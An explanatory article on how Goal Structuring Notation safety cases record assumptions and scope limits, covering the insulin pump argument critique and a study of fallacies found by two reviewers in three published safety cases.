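# Assumption and context elements in safety case notations: how they record scope limits and how readers miss them

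## How Goal Structuring Notation records assumptions, context and justifications

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers write safety cases for aircraft, railways, nuclear plants, medical devices and military equipment. "Assurance case" is the broader term, which also covers arguments about security, availability and other properties. *Annexe 5*, guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), applies the idea to AI systems.

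Volunteers in the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a UK professional network, maintain the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard*. *Version 3* (2021) defines an assurance case as a "reasoned and compelling argument" that a system, service or organisation will work as intended "for a defined application in a defined environment". Because the argument applies only to that application and environment, every safety case has scope limits, which are restrictions on the conditions, users, attackers or period that its main claim covers.

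Several groups of people need to know those limits. The standard names system developers, engineers, independent assessors and certification authorities. *Assurance Case Guidance* (SCSC, 2021), from the same working group, gives a longer list that includes operators, maintainers, insurers and shareholders, with members of the public as possible affected parties. These readers use the case to decide, for example, whether to deploy, change or retire a system, so the guidance includes "the limits of the validity of the case" in the information a case should communicate.

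### Six elements and two links

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a graphical notation that draws a safety argument as linked boxes for claims, reasoning, evidence and background. It originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, and its designers drew heavily on Stephen Toulmin's work on the structure of arguments. GSN users from universities and industry agreed on the first standard in 2011. The second version followed in 2018, and the latest, Version 3, came out in May 2021.

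The core notation has six elements.

| Element | Shape | What the author writes in it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim, stated as a single proposition |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | The reasoning that connects a goal to the goals beneath it |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence |
| Context | Box with rounded ends | A reference to background information, or a statement of it |
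| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement deliberately left without support |
| Justification | Oval marked J | The reason for a claim or for a step in the argument |

Two kinds of arrow join the elements of a Goal Structuring Notation diagram. SupportedBy, which has a solid arrowhead, runs from a goal to the goals, strategies or solutions that support it, and from a strategy to goals. InContextOf, which has a hollow arrowhead, runs from a goal or strategy to a context, an assumption or a justification. The core notation allows no other connections.

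Because of that short list, no SupportedBy arrow may start at an assumption, so an author who has evidence for one cannot attach the evidence to it. SCSC intends this, because an assumption is something the author asserts as true and therefore has no further argument supporting it. Drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true. The working group leaves it "up to the reader" to decide whether the top goal has adequate support, and the reader needs to see the assumptions to do so.

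### The all-hazards example

The standard introduces assumptions with a diagram in which the strategy "Argument by appeal to elimination of all hazards" appears beside the assumption "All credible hazards have been identified".

Let H be the set of all credible hazards and L the list that the engineers have drawn up. Beneath the strategy, the author writes one goal for each hazard on L and supports each goal with evidence. If all those goals are true, the engineers have dealt with every hazard on L. The strategy is about every hazard in H, so the author also needs the assumption, which states that every credible hazard is on the list (H ⊆ L). If even one is missing, every goal under the strategy can be true and the conclusion still false.

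A larger drawing in SCSC's *GSN Community Standard Version 2* (2018) has the top goal "Control System is acceptably safe to operate" and lower goals for three hazards. The engineers have eliminated H1, and they put the probability of H2 at less than one in a million per year and of H3 at less than one in a thousand per year. The evidence is formal verification (mathematical proof about the design) and fault tree analysis, which traces how component failures combine to produce a hazard. An oval at the side contains the words "All hazards have been identified". The figures for H2 and H3 don't cover any hazard that the engineers failed to identify.

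Authors can also present the completeness of the hazard list as a goal, which is a claim that needs support, instead of an assumption. In another of its examples, SCSC draws the goal "All relevant hazards are identified" next to a second goal stating that the system meets all hazard integrity requirements. A software safety template in the same standard uses both treatments. It records the correctness of the system hazard list as an assumption, but has a separate module for the argument that the list of ways the software may contribute to each hazard is complete.

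The standard's longest worked example, a partly developed case for a factory press, has neither. Its top goal is "Press is acceptably safe to operate within CCC Whatford Plant". One strategy beneath it is to address "all identified operating hazards", and a context element refers to the list of them. Three goals follow, each about an operator trapped by part of the machine. No element states that the list is complete. In the commentary, SCSC tells authors to record any significant assumption behind a strategy, but the drawing contains none. The gap between "identified hazards" and "acceptably safe" is the same as in the two-box example, and here a reader can notice it only from the word "identified".

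### What each side element does to a claim

Context, assumption and justification elements look alike because all three attach to the side of a goal or strategy, but different rules apply to them.

According to SCSC, context elements "define or constrain the scope" of a claim. A context can only name a contractor, or it can restrict the claim to one factory. It applies to the whole argument supporting the goal or strategy it is attached to, so the author need not repeat it further down, and nothing there should contradict or undermine it.

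An assumption attached to a goal means that the author asserts the claim only when the assumption is true. A goal G with an assumption A beside it therefore means "if A, then G", although the rectangle contains only G. An assumption attached to a strategy means that the goals below the strategy are enough to support the goal above it, provided that the assumption is true. Like contexts, assumptions also apply to the parts of the argument below them, so the author need not repeat them.

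A justification gives the author's reason for including a claim, wording it in a certain way or choosing a certain line of argument. It does not change the claim's meaning. It applies only where it is linked, so if the same reason applies elsewhere, the author has to write it again or draw another link to it.

The inheritance rules for assumptions and context have changed between versions of the GSN standard. In Origin Consulting (York)'s *GSN Community Standard Version 1* (2011), the definitions let assumptions carry down the argument but have no such rule for context, which Version 2 added. Both versions also contain the sentence "The scope of an assumption is the entire argument", followed immediately by the narrower statement that the assumption is connected to the argument supporting its goal. Version 3 has neither wording. It applies an assumption on a goal to "the entirety of the relevant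 argument" but does not define "relevant".

This matters because a goal also depends on the assumptions attached to the goals that support it. Suppose that goals G2 and G3 together support G1, and the author attaches an assumption to G3. G1 now depends on that assumption too, but the inheritance rule covers only what lies beneath G3. No rule in the core notation obliges the author to show the assumption beside G1, which may be several pages away in a large case. The sentence about "the entire argument" could have prompted a reader to look for assumptions anywhere in the structure. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard* (2021), a set of slides on the changes in Version 3, gives no reason for dropping that sentence.

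### How a scope limit can drop out of view

Suppose someone adds the assumption "Only trained operators use the press" to the top goal of the press example. The standard contains no such assumption, but it is an ordinary one to make, and it excludes untrained users, whom the press could injure.

The first page shows the assumption, but to the side of the main argument. By convention, the argument runs down the page from the most abstract claim to the evidence. SCSC says that goals "carry the logical burden of the argument". Context, assumptions and justifications go to the left and right. A reader who follows the solid arrows from the top goal to an inspection report passes through goals, strategies and solutions, but no assumptions.

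The goal one level down is that the designers have sufficiently mitigated the hazard of hands trapped in the drive machinery. This goal inherits the limit to trained operators, so the author doesn't need to repeat the limit there, and won't if they follow the advice to keep diagrams brief.

When an argument does not fit on one diagram, the standard uses a shaded triangle to show that it continues on another. The element at the bottom of the first diagram, typically a goal or a strategy, should reappear "as an exact copy" at the top of the next. The rule does not require the author to copy the side elements that the goal has inherited, though nothing forbids it. If the author leaves them out, an engineer who receives only the second diagram, perhaps because she specialises in drive machinery, sees a claim about operators' hands with no restriction on who the operators are.

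A very large case may also have an overview, which in GSN is called the architecture view. It shows the argument as a set of modules with arrows between them. The working group states that "Goals, strategies, solutions and context are not shown" there. The view omits this detail by design, and because it omits the claims along with their limits, readers can't take an unlimited claim directly from it. They can still see that one module supports another. According to the working group's slides, a support arrow between modules includes the context in scope, so a single arrow can represent support that holds only under several restrictions that the view doesn't show.

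Information can also be lost earlier, because a context element may simply refer to a document. SCSC advises authors that they need not summarise the document in the box. In the press case, one context element reads only "Press Operation". If the operating document restricts the press to certain materials or shift patterns, the diagram refers to that document but doesn't state the restriction.

These rules cover how to draw goal structures, and the standard contains no study of how people read them. That readers will come away believing the unlimited claim is therefore an inference from the layout. But readers who know the inheritance rule will go back up the argument to look for limits, and most people start on the first page, where a limit on the top goal appears. The inference is stronger for a limit attached low in the structure, which someone reading the top goal has no reason to expect,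 and for anyone who sees only an extract.

Beginners are especially likely to miss inherited assumptions. SCSC says the introductory part of the standard is enough for a novice to read and understand a goal structure. That part explains that a claim is valid only if its assumptions are valid, but the rule that goals inherit assumptions from the goals above them appears only in the formal definitions that follow. A novice who reads only the introduction will therefore not learn that an assumption on page one can apply to a goal on page six.

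### Module interfaces as a safeguard

The working group guarded against losing scope limits in one setting, where several organisations each write part of a safety case. Each part can be a module with a published interface that lists what the module offers to other modules and what it needs from them. Version 3 was the first to define these interfaces explicitly.

By default, a module's interface contains all its public goals, which are those that other modules may cite. It must also contain the full text of the contexts, assumptions and justifications relevant to each of those goals. SCSC specifies that this means everything in scope for a goal, "which may be more than the context directly linked to the goal". An author therefore has to collect the inherited limits and write them out, and do so again for any shorter interface published for a particular partner. If one module sits inside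 another and the outer module passes a goal along, the contextual elements should go with that goal.

Whoever joins two modules has to compare their limits. In the standard's example, one module needs a property to hold seven days a week. Another module provides a goal with that property, but its context restricts the support to Monday to Friday. The join is invalid, even if the evidence for Monday to Friday is good.

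This safeguard is the only part of the standard that requires inherited limits to reappear in full next to the claim they restrict, but it has gaps. It applies only to interfaces between modules, so it does not help with a single argument spread over ten pages. The author decides which elements are relevant, and SCSC concedes that working out what to record is "extremely difficult for complex systems", giving the example of evidence from a test processor that runs at a different speed from the real one. The agreement between modules can also abbreviate the limits again. In the standard's sample table, the entry for shared context consists of the labels "Context C9; Assumption A2", and an alternative diagram replaces the individual elements with one box that refers to the interface. Finally, the comparison checks whether modules are consistent with each other, so it can miss a false assumption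 that both share.

### A system with no common mode failures

The working group lists using a context element where an assumption belongs as a common mistake in GSN. Its example shows a goal with the claim that a system has a failure rate below one in a million per year, next to a context element with the text "System has no common mode failures". SCSC comments that this text would be more appropriate as an assumption.

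The one-sentence comment uses a well-chosen example. In a common mode failure, several components fail together in the same way, so the backup fails along with the component it backs up. Suppose a machine has two protection channels and each fails once in a thousand demands. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together once in a million demands. If a shared fault disables both once in ten thousand demands, they fail together at least a hundred times as often as the engineers calculated. A very low failure rate claimed for a system with backups usually depends on a statement of this kind.

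Under Version 3, the correction changes the statement's label but not where it applies, since contexts and assumptions carry down the argument in the same way. A context element usually holds a definition or the name of a document, which a reader has little cause to dispute, while the letter A marks a statement that nobody has supported. The distinction is not sharp, because the standard also lets authors put a statement in a context element and treats that statement as an assertion in the argument. The working group also warns against the opposite misuse, in which an author puts a fault tree in a context element although it is evidence and belongs in a solution.

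Relabelling the statement still leaves it unchecked. Elsewhere, in advice on building an argument upwards from the evidence, SCSC tells authors to check back down the structure after adding each higher goal. It notes that they may then find the argument needs "a demonstration of absence of common causes". In that case, the engineers have to show that the same condition holds. The standard has no rule for when such a condition may stay an assumption and when somebody has to demonstrate it.

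### What the staged review asks for

Reviewers could still consider an assumption that authors may leave unsupported. The standard describes its review process as having "four steps, at least", but lists five, ordered from easiest to hardest. A reviewer who cannot complete a step may do well to stop there.

In Step 1, comprehension, the reviewer identifies the key claims, strategies, assumptions, context and evidence, and checks that the author has used the notation correctly. The descriptions of the other four steps don't mention assumptions by name.

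In Step 2, the reviewer checks the form of the argument, looking for circular reasoning, disconnected fragments, evidence with no clear role and unsupported claims. The reviewer will find an unsupported goal at this step but will pass an unsupported assumption, because the notation prescribes that assumptions have no support.

In step 3 the reviewer asks whether the author has expressed enough for a reader to understand the argument fully, and may require more context before going on. This could reveal a missing scope limit. But because the reviewer is checking whether the meaning is clear, a false assumption could pass this step if it is clearly stated.

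In step 4, criticism, the reviewer weighs six qualities listed by SCSC: coverage, dependency, definition, directness, relevance and robustness. Scope limits come under definition. An argument that assures safety only in a narrow setting, such as "The system is safe on Tuesdays", may be insufficient for approving the system. A reviewer who applies this test has to compare the argument's limits with how people will actually use the system, which is the right comparison. But the test deals with limits that are too narrow for the decision. It does not establish whether the system really will run only on Tuesdays, or whether the person who signs the approval will have seen that limit.

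Coverage is more closely related to the all-hazards assumption but doesn't fully address it. The standard's example of poor coverage is a conclusion about all hazards supported by evidence for only some of the known ones. The example doesn't include hazards that nobody has identified.

In the added fifth step, the reviewer audits the evidence, confirming that each item exists, that it supports the claim made for it and that competent people produced it. In SCSC's example, if the author claims that all hazards "have been closed out in the hazard log", the reviewer should check the log. This check establishes that the engineers have dealt with every hazard in the log, but it does not test the assumption that every hazard is in the log.

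No step, then, requires anyone to check an assumption against evidence. The fifth step does ask reviewers to consider facts that the author left out, and a reviewer who knows of an unlisted hazard could use it to overturn the argument. This depends on what the reviewer happens to know. The working group calls this step one of the most difficult parts of the work and says that reviewers usually know less about the system than the author does.

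SCSC comes closer to a requirement in its rules for reusable argument patterns, where it asks authors to point out "assumptions that need to be discharged" once someone has applied the pattern. Version 3 also introduced the Assurance Claim Point, a mark on a link or element that points to a separate argument for trusting it. The standard allows the mark on elements that refer to a document or other artefact, such as solutions and contexts. The working group's slides from the same month also list assumptions, but the standard does not. An author can still place the mark on the arrow leading to an assumption, or use the standard's notation for challenges to dispute the assumption itself. All of these are for an author or reviewer who has already decided that the assumption needs attention.

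According to SCSC's companion guidance, assumptions should be traceable to their source, and anything an author asserts without evidence should be self-evidently true to practitioners in the field. Self-evidence is a demanding standard, and "All credible hazards have been identified" is unlikely to meet it for any new system. The standard also refers only to practitioners, although the readers listed in the guidance include shareholders and the public.

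It is debatable whether the notation is to blame for any of this. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) attributes the weakness of many safety cases to practice. It argues that existing notations already provide everything a compelling case needs, and that the problems arise because people write the case after the fact, are influenced by confirmation bias, and leave the case to become "shelf-ware". The all-hazards example partly supports this view. An author who wants the completeness of the hazard list checked can draw it as a goal. A reviewer will then notice at step 2 if the goal has no support, and will look at the evidence at step 5. But the author has to choose to do this, knowing that the oval is less work, and none of the five steps tells the reviewer to ask for the rectangle.

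## The insulin pump argument and the meaning of a context element

A published safety argument for an insulin pump refers to its hazard list only by naming a document in a context element. It does not state the list's completeness as an assumption or a goal. Whether anyone has to check the list depends on what a context element means, and Graydon (2014) showed in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context* that the main definitions of GSN do not settle that meaning.

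*A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) uses a hypothetical insulin pump to illustrate a new way of organising a safety case. Patrick Graydon, one of the paper's four authors, criticises the method in a later analysis.

### The pump argument

The top goal is "Insulin pump is adequately safe for routine use". A strategy, "Argument over credible hazards", leads to five goals, each a claim that one risk to the patient is adequately mitigated. The risks are hypoglycaemia (low blood sugar), hyperglycaemia (high blood sugar), electric shock, infection and an allergic reaction to the pump's materials.

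Three context elements beside the top goal name the pump's design documentation, the details of patient types and usage environments, and the definition of "adequately safe" and "routine use". A fourth, beside the strategy, reads "List of credible hazards". No element in the diagram states that the list is complete.

A simpler diagram earlier in the same paper does contain such a statement. It shows a hazard list as context and, near it, the assumption "All hazards are completely and correctly identified". When Hawkins and colleagues redraw that diagram to introduce their method, they omit the assumption and put a small black rectangle on the arrow to the hazard list.

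### Assurance Claim Points

The black rectangle is an Assurance Claim Point, a mark used in what Hawkins and colleagues call an assured safety argument. This has two parts. The safety argument contains only claims about the system and its risks. The confidence argument gives the reasons for believing the safety argument, and each mark points to the relevant part of it. Hawkins and colleagues separated the two because combined arguments tended to become so long and rambling that necessary elements went missing.

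The mark can go on three kinds of link. If it is on a link between a goal and its supporting goals, or on a link to evidence, the author must give reasons to think that those goals or that evidence are sufficient. If it is on a link to a context element, the author must show that the context is appropriate (right for this system and this use) and trustworthy (free from flaws).

At each point, a sceptical reader should find grounds for believing the assertion, a list of the remaining gaps in knowledge (called assurance deficits) and a case for tolerating those gaps. An author can argue that a gap is tolerable because contrary evidence is unlikely to exist, or because the rest of the argument depends little on the point in doubt.

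The top level of the pump argument has five claim points. One covers the decision to argue hazard by hazard, which the authors regard as widely accepted and simple to defend. Another covers the hazard list, which the confidence argument must show is "complete and correct", since an omission might invalidate the safety claim. The other three cover the accuracy of the design documentation, the accuracy of the details about patients and environments, and how well the definitions match the way people actually operate the pump. The authors note that the argument may not be valid if a hospital uses the device in an unplanned way.

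Hawkins and colleagues give an argument only for the point about the design documentation. They ask whether a commercial word processor could have corrupted the document, whether the argument cites the right version, and whether patients might alter their pumps. They answer the last question by saying that patients are generally responsible, that nobody has reported tampering, and that the pump's own checks would probably detect it. They describe the hazard list in two sentences but don't argue for it. That is reasonable in an illustration, but it means that readers never see what evidence would show a hazard list to be complete. They also concede that arguing every point may be impractical in a large case, and advise giving priority to the points behind the most significant reductions in risk.

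### Three readings of one box

Graydon uses the control system drawing from the GSN standard to find out what a context element does. In the drawing, a context element with the text "Control System Definition" appears beside the goal "Control System is acceptably safe to operate". Graydon distinguishes three things the element's author might mean.

| Reading | What the author means | Effect on the argument |
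|---|---|---|
| Claim | The system in operation matches the definition | The argument has another premise, which someone must check, because a false premise undermines the conclusion |
| Identification | This is the system the argument is about | The meaning is clearer, but nothing in the element can be true or false |
| Pointer | The reader can find details in this document | The effect is indeterminate, because a reader could look up anything there |

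Suppose the manufacturer changes a valve after the engineers have written the definition. If the context element is a claim, it is now false and the argument fails. If it identifies the system, the argument may still be sound, but it covers only the old design and not the one in operation. If it is only a pointer, nobody can say how the change affects the argument.

In 2014, the most authoritative descriptions of GSN were Tim Kelly's 1998 doctoral thesis and Version 1 of the standard. Graydon found examples in them that support different interpretations of context. One context element in the thesis defines "sufficient" as meeting a target failure rate of one in a million per flight hour, which is plainly identification. "Operating Role and Context", beside the control system goal, looks more like a pointer, because the goal contains no such words to explain. Another element lists the component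 failures behind a fault tree. It seems to record where the evidence came from, and fits neither interpretation. Discussion with Kelly also suggested that lower goals may inherit the understanding a context creates rather than the document itself.

Later work also supports the premise that people who use GSN don't all mean the same thing by a context element. *Service Dependability with Continuously Revised Assurance Cases by Multiple Stakeholders* (2015) describes a project that used context elements to state assumptions, including assumed properties of the system. *OntoGSN* (2025), a machine-readable model of the notation, puts contexts and solutions in a single class of references to artefacts, which is close to the pointer reading. Neither is evidence that a misreading caused harm.

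### The conflict over the hazard list

Under version 1 of the standard, authors should not use context for information "intended to support the validity of a claim". Graydon concludes that this rules out the claim reading, because a statement that the system matches its definition would be such information.

In assured safety arguments, context elements must be read as making claims. In his analysis, attaching one makes two claims. The first, which he calls acceptable instantiation, is that the document is what its name implies, so that "List of credible hazards" really is the list for this pump. The second, fitness for role, is that the document has every property the argument beneath it requires. For the hazard list, that property is completeness.

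His evidence for this is that the step from five mitigated risks to a safe pump works only if there is no sixth credible hazard, and no goal, assumption or justification in the pump diagram rules one out. The context element therefore has to rule it out, which the standard forbids.

A defender of the 2011 method could answer that the context element supports nothing and that the completeness claim belongs to the confidence argument. But anyone who reads only the safety argument then relies on a claim that does not appear in it.

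### Two reviewers and one unread list

Graydon illustrates the danger with a thought experiment in which several people share the review of a large argument. Reviewer A gets the part where the hazard list appears as context, reads the element as explaining the term "hazard list", and sees nothing to check. Reviewer B gets a lower part that inherits the same context, reads the element as a claim that the list is the right one and fit for its role, and assumes that somebody has already checked this claim. Neither checks the list, so the system might enter service with a significant hazard unaddressed.

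He reports no real review in which this happened and no measurement of how often reviewers disagree about context. The scenario shows that the failure is possible under the rules as written, but how likely it is remains unknown.

Two reviewers could agree on what the context element means and still miss the problem. If both took it as an explanation, neither would check the list, and only a reviewer who noticed that the argument never mentions completeness would catch the omission. A remedy therefore has to settle what context means and also state the completeness claim separately.

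In a companion example, reviewer C treats the operating context document as a limit on the situations to which the argument applies, and so may see no need to check its statement about how people will use the system. Another stakeholder, D, reads the same statement and assumes that the review confirmed it. The document records the limit, but nobody has established that actual use stays within it.

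### Context as definition only

Graydon proposes that a context element should do nothing except explain a term. Its text must have the form "X : Y", where X is a phrase in the argument and Y is its explanation, naming a document where appropriate. His other rules are these:

- The definition covers the element it is attached to, everything that supports that element in the same module, and the side elements attached to any of these.
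- Readers judge the argument as if each defined term had been replaced by its definition.
- Authors may not give one term two definitions that apply to the same element, or define a term by way of itself.
- Authors should make defined terms look different, for example with italics, colour or underlining.
- Authors should not choose defined terms whose ordinary meaning might mislead a reader.

A definition is neither true nor false, so the confidence argument no longer has to show that the context is true. Reviewers instead ask whether a term could have more than one meaning and whether its definition rules out the unintended ones.

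Graydon's revised pump argument turns the completeness of the hazard list into a goal. It has a new goal, "All credible hazards are adequately managed", between the top goal and the strategy. The strategy now covers "identified credible hazards", which a context element defines as the hazards listed in the hazard log. The revision keeps the five goals about individual risks, with "managed" in place of "mitigated", and adds a sixth, "Hazard log contains all credible hazards".

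The condition H ⊆ L, which was an assumption in the all-hazards example, is now a claim that needs support. Graydon sees no need for an Assurance Claim Point on the step from these six goals to "All credible hazards are adequately managed", because the only remaining question is whether the five goals match the log, and a reviewer will obviously compare the two.

In the thought experiment, reviewer A would still read the context element and check nothing, but that would now be correct. Reviewer B could not infer from the element that anyone had vouched for the list. Whoever reviewed the goals under the strategy would find the completeness claim among them and see whether it had evidence. The remedy doesn't supply that evidence, and it is still as hard to show that engineers have thought of every credible hazard.

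### Substituting "routine use"

The revised argument defines "routine use" as use that follows the user's guide, to treat the conditions listed in the treatment guidelines. The original goal reads:

> Insulin pump is adequately safe for routine use.

Replacing the one term gives:

> Insulin pump is adequately safe for use that follows the user's guide and treats a condition listed in the treatment guidelines.

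The longer sentence excludes a patient who departs from the guide and a doctor who prescribes the pump for an unlisted condition. It also excludes a hospital that uses the pump in an unplanned way, if that use departs from the guide. In the 2011 version, such a hospital was a reason to doubt the argument. With the longer sentence, the hospital's staff can tell from the top goal that they need to ask.

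Graydon also defines the other terms in the goal. "Insulin pump" means the device described in the design document, as shipped to wholesalers, and "adequately safe" refers to the definition in a named standard or guidance document. The words "as shipped" appear to exclude pumps that patients have altered from the claim, whereas Hawkins and colleagues had argued that tampering was unlikely and detectable. An author who wants to cover altered pumps would need to say so in a goal.

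Substitution shows that the user's guide restricts the claim, but not what the guide forbids, so a reader still has to open the guide. It also doesn't show whether patients follow the guide, so the claim could be true and apply to only a few of the people who wear the pump.

Substitution also changes only elements that contain the term. "Risk of infection adequately managed" does not contain "routine use", so the goal still has no limit on use after substitution, although the definition formally covers it. Read literally, the goal claims more than the top goal needs. If the evidence concerns only routine use, the author has to add those words to the goal before substitution can show the limit there.

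A definition can also determine whether an argument covers an attacker. Lower in the 2011 argument, a context element defines "commanded infusions" as those that occur at times and in amounts requested by the patient. Some pumps communicate over Bluetooth, and Hawkins and colleagues warn that the definition might be inappropriate if it does not make clear whether an infusion caused by a Bluetooth attack counts as commanded. Substituting the definition for the term suggests that such an infusion is uncommanded, because the patient did not request it. The goal about uncommanded infusions then covers the attack, and evidence about component failures alone would not be enough to support that goal.

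### What the remedy costs

GSN authors use context for more than definitions. Graydon lists six possible functions: explaining terms, linking to documents, asserting premises, giving background, recording the circumstances in which someone wrote the argument, and keeping the text short. Under his rule, authors should use context only to explain terms, and should link to documents only where they help to do so. They should put premises in goals, justifications or goals cited from other modules. He doubts that background has any other use, and notes that much of an author's situation, such as the colour of their clothing, is irrelevant.

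The main drawback of the new rule is that it makes arguments longer. A single hazard log can serve as a list of hazards, a source of information on their severity and a sign of a project's progress. An unrestricted context element can refer to the log once for all three purposes. Under the new rule, the author may have to write several definitions or reword the goals to include the defined terms. Graydon considers this acceptable for the sake of clarity. He reports no trial in which authors or reviewers used the revised form, so its effect on misreading has not been measured, and neither has the original risk.

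He acknowledged that any change to a notation fails if people choose not to use it. He had found no function of context that his proposal did not cover, but there were very few published examples to examine.

### What later versions and papers did

SCSC did not adopt the rule or list the 2014 paper in the references of Version 2 (2018) or Version 3 (2021) of the standard. Both versions keep the ban on using context as support but still treat a contextual statement as an assertion. They also recommend context elements as replacements for several older symbols. One of those symbols recorded constraints such as "Source code of component not available for inspection", which is a claim about a project and can be false.

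Some advice in Version 3 overlaps with Graydon's proposal. SCSC tells authors to add a context element that precisely defines words such as "normal" and "appropriate". However, it allows "safe" to go undefined in a top goal, reasoning that the argument beneath defines it, whereas Graydon defines "adequately safe" at the start. SCSC also tells authors to be careful when they redefine a word like "software" at successive levels, but Graydon's rules would forbid redefining it at all.

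Version 3 did adopt the Assurance Claim Point. SCSC reprints part of the insulin pump argument, now with two marks for each context element. The mark on the arrow concerns whether the document is appropriate, and the mark on the element concerns whether it is trustworthy. As in 2011, the example deals with the design documentation and leaves the hazard list undeveloped. Version 3 therefore contains both sides of the conflict, because authors may not use context to support a claim but may attach an argument that the context is trustworthy.

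The marks would show reviewer A that the hazard list needs an argument. But they are optional, so a context element without one is still correct GSN, and a reviewer cannot object to the missing mark as they could to a goal with no support.

Hawkins has continued to use claim points for this purpose. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* (Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson, 2024) states that an argument about mitigating all hazards needs a confidence argument that the engineers have identified them all. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, also by Hawkins, favours better practice over new notation, which counts against remedies of this kind, though it is not a reply to the 2014 paper.

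*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) gives side elements a mathematical effect. It treats a goal G with an assumption A as the conditional claim "G given A" and keeps every goal above it conditional on A as well. This meets Graydon's demand for a defined effect on confidence, though it does so for assumptions. It also carries the limit up to the main claim, which the inheritance rules in the GSN standard do not do.

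The closest adoption of his rule is outside the GSN standard. The Object Management Group (OMG), an industry standards body, publishes a common data model for assurance cases. Its issue tracker holds text for the *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, v2.4* that cites the 2014 paper as the source of its context element. The text defines the element as "PHRASE is interpreted as EXPLICATION", which is equivalent to "X : Y". By contrast, SCSC's own mapping from GSN to the OMG model gives a context element two functions, only one of which is explanatory. If the author leaves the explication empty, the OMG text has the reader interpret the phrase in the context of another element, perhaps a document. This allows the pointer reading again, because an author could attach a whole hazard log to a phrase without specifying what the reader should take from it.

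## Three published safety cases checked for fallacies

Graydon's example of two reviewers who each leave a hazard list unchecked is hypothetical, but *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) reports what two real reviewers found when they read the same three safety cases. A fallacy is an error in reasoning that leaves a conclusion without proper support. The reviewers agreed on a list of 45 fallacies, but only eight had been noticed by both.

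The researchers had earlier analysed several failed systems, including a low-altitude warning system whose failure contributed to a major airline accident. They suspected that faulty reasoning was common in safety arguments, so they checked published ones for it.

### How the reviewers worked

Greenwell and colleagues found eight public safety arguments from fields including air traffic management, rail transit and nuclear engineering. They chose three that people without expertise in the field could follow.

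EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe, prepared a safety case for Reduced Vertical Separation Minimums (RVSM), a plan to fit more traffic into the airspace by letting aircraft fly closer together vertically. The reviewers read only the GSN version of the argument, which fills nine pages of an appendix.

Nagra, the organisation responsible for disposing of Switzerland's radioactive waste, produced the *Project Opalinus Clay Safety Report*. It assesses an underground repository for spent fuel and other long-lived waste in a clay formation in northern Switzerland. In 22 pages of bulleted text, the report argues that the clay is stable enough for the repository to meet its safety requirements for at least ten million years.

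The remaining document was a preliminary study of whether one safety case could cover the whole airspace of EUROCONTROL's member states. The reviewers read its main GSN diagrams, which take up two pages.

Two of the paper's authors read each case independently, highlighting any reasoning that looked faulty and writing a note to explain the problem. They then combined their notes and agreed which ones described real fallacies. They judged the form of the arguments and did not assess whether the systems were safe.

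### Eight fallacies out of 45

| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Agreed total | Both reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RVSM | 15 | 18 | 29 | 4 |
| Opalinus Clay | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Whole airspace | 10 | 8 | 14 | 4 |
| All three | 28 | 26 | 45 | 8 |

Greenwell and colleagues do not give the figures in the last column, which can be calculated from the others. The agreed total counts a fallacy once even if both reviewers flagged it, so the overlap is A + B − total. This gives 15 + 18 − 29 = 4 for RVSM and 10 + 8 − 14 = 4 for the whole airspace. In the Opalinus Clay case, the reviewers later decided that one of A's three items was valid reasoning, which leaves two fallacies and no overlap. Both reviewers therefore flagged 8 of the 45 fallacies, or 18%.

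That figure needs a caveat because sixteen of the RVSM fallacies were classed as "using the wrong reasons", meaning that the premises do not support the claim. For example, the argument gives four premises for the claim that there is sufficient evidence of a valid design for flight crew training. Only one concerns validity, and the other three state that EUROCONTROL has specified various parts of the training.

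Fifteen of the sixteen were repeats of a single inference. Reviewer B marked every repeat, while reviewer A marked the first few and ignored the rest. If A had marked all fifteen, the reviewers would have agreed on 19 of the 45 flagged fallacies, or 42%. If the repeated inference counts as one fallacy, they agreed on 5 of 31, or 16%.

Some of the disagreement may be over what to call a fallacy. Graydon notes in *Formal Assurance Arguments* that a single bad step can fit the definitions of several fallacies, so perfect agreement is unlikely. But the reviewers also disagreed about where the problems were. Each flagged two passages of the RVSM argument for ambiguous language, and they chose different passages. Reviewer A found more kinds of fallacy, perhaps because he had more training in logic. The two reviewers' findings overlapped so little that a third reviewer would probably have found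 more problems.

### What the repository case left out

The ten-million-year claim depends on what people do near the repository, since someone might drill into it. Nagra's argument considers only intrusions possible with "present-day technology or moderate developments thereof". It therefore does not cover anyone who digs with more advanced equipment, although it covers a period about two thousand times as long as recorded history. With the limit written into it, the claim would read roughly as follows:

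> The repository will meet its safety requirements for at least ten million years, provided that nobody intrudes using technology far beyond today's.

Greenwell and colleagues find it hard to imagine how Nagra could have avoided this assumption, but warn that unforeseen inventions could make the analysis irrelevant. No evidence about the technology of the distant future exists, so nobody can validate the assumption the way engineers can check a failure rate. Engineers can make intrusion less likely, and Nagra has since defined a provisional protection zone around its planned repository, where drilling and other intrusive work would be inadvisable. The zone can work only if future generations know about and respect it, and it doesn't extend the safety argument to intruders with better equipment.

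The paper does not make clear whether the intrusion assumption is among the 45 fallacies. Greenwell and colleagues criticise three passages in the repository case but count only two fallacies there, both omissions of key evidence, and don't say which passages they counted. An assumption that openly limits an argument need not be a fallacy, so a tally of fallacies can leave out some of the most important scope limits.

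Another of the three passages concerns how Nagra chose which uncertainties to analyse. A panel of experts selected the scenarios. The safety case describes the process and calls the choice "a matter of expert judgment", but it does not list the scenarios that panel members suggested and the panel rejected. Greenwell and colleagues say it should mention some of them and explain why the panel left them out.

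This omission is harder for a reader to deal with than the intrusion assumption. Readers can see from the sentence about present-day technology what the argument excludes, and can disagree with it, but they learn only that the expert panel excluded something. The panel may have had good reasons for every rejection, but an outside reader cannot check them.

The remaining passage states, without evidence, that the analysis treats uncertainties pessimistically or conservatively. A reader who accepts this may worry too little about the rejected scenarios.

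Reviewer B flagged nothing in the repository case, so with B as the only reviewer, the study would have recorded no problem with any of these passages.

### Handovers between regions

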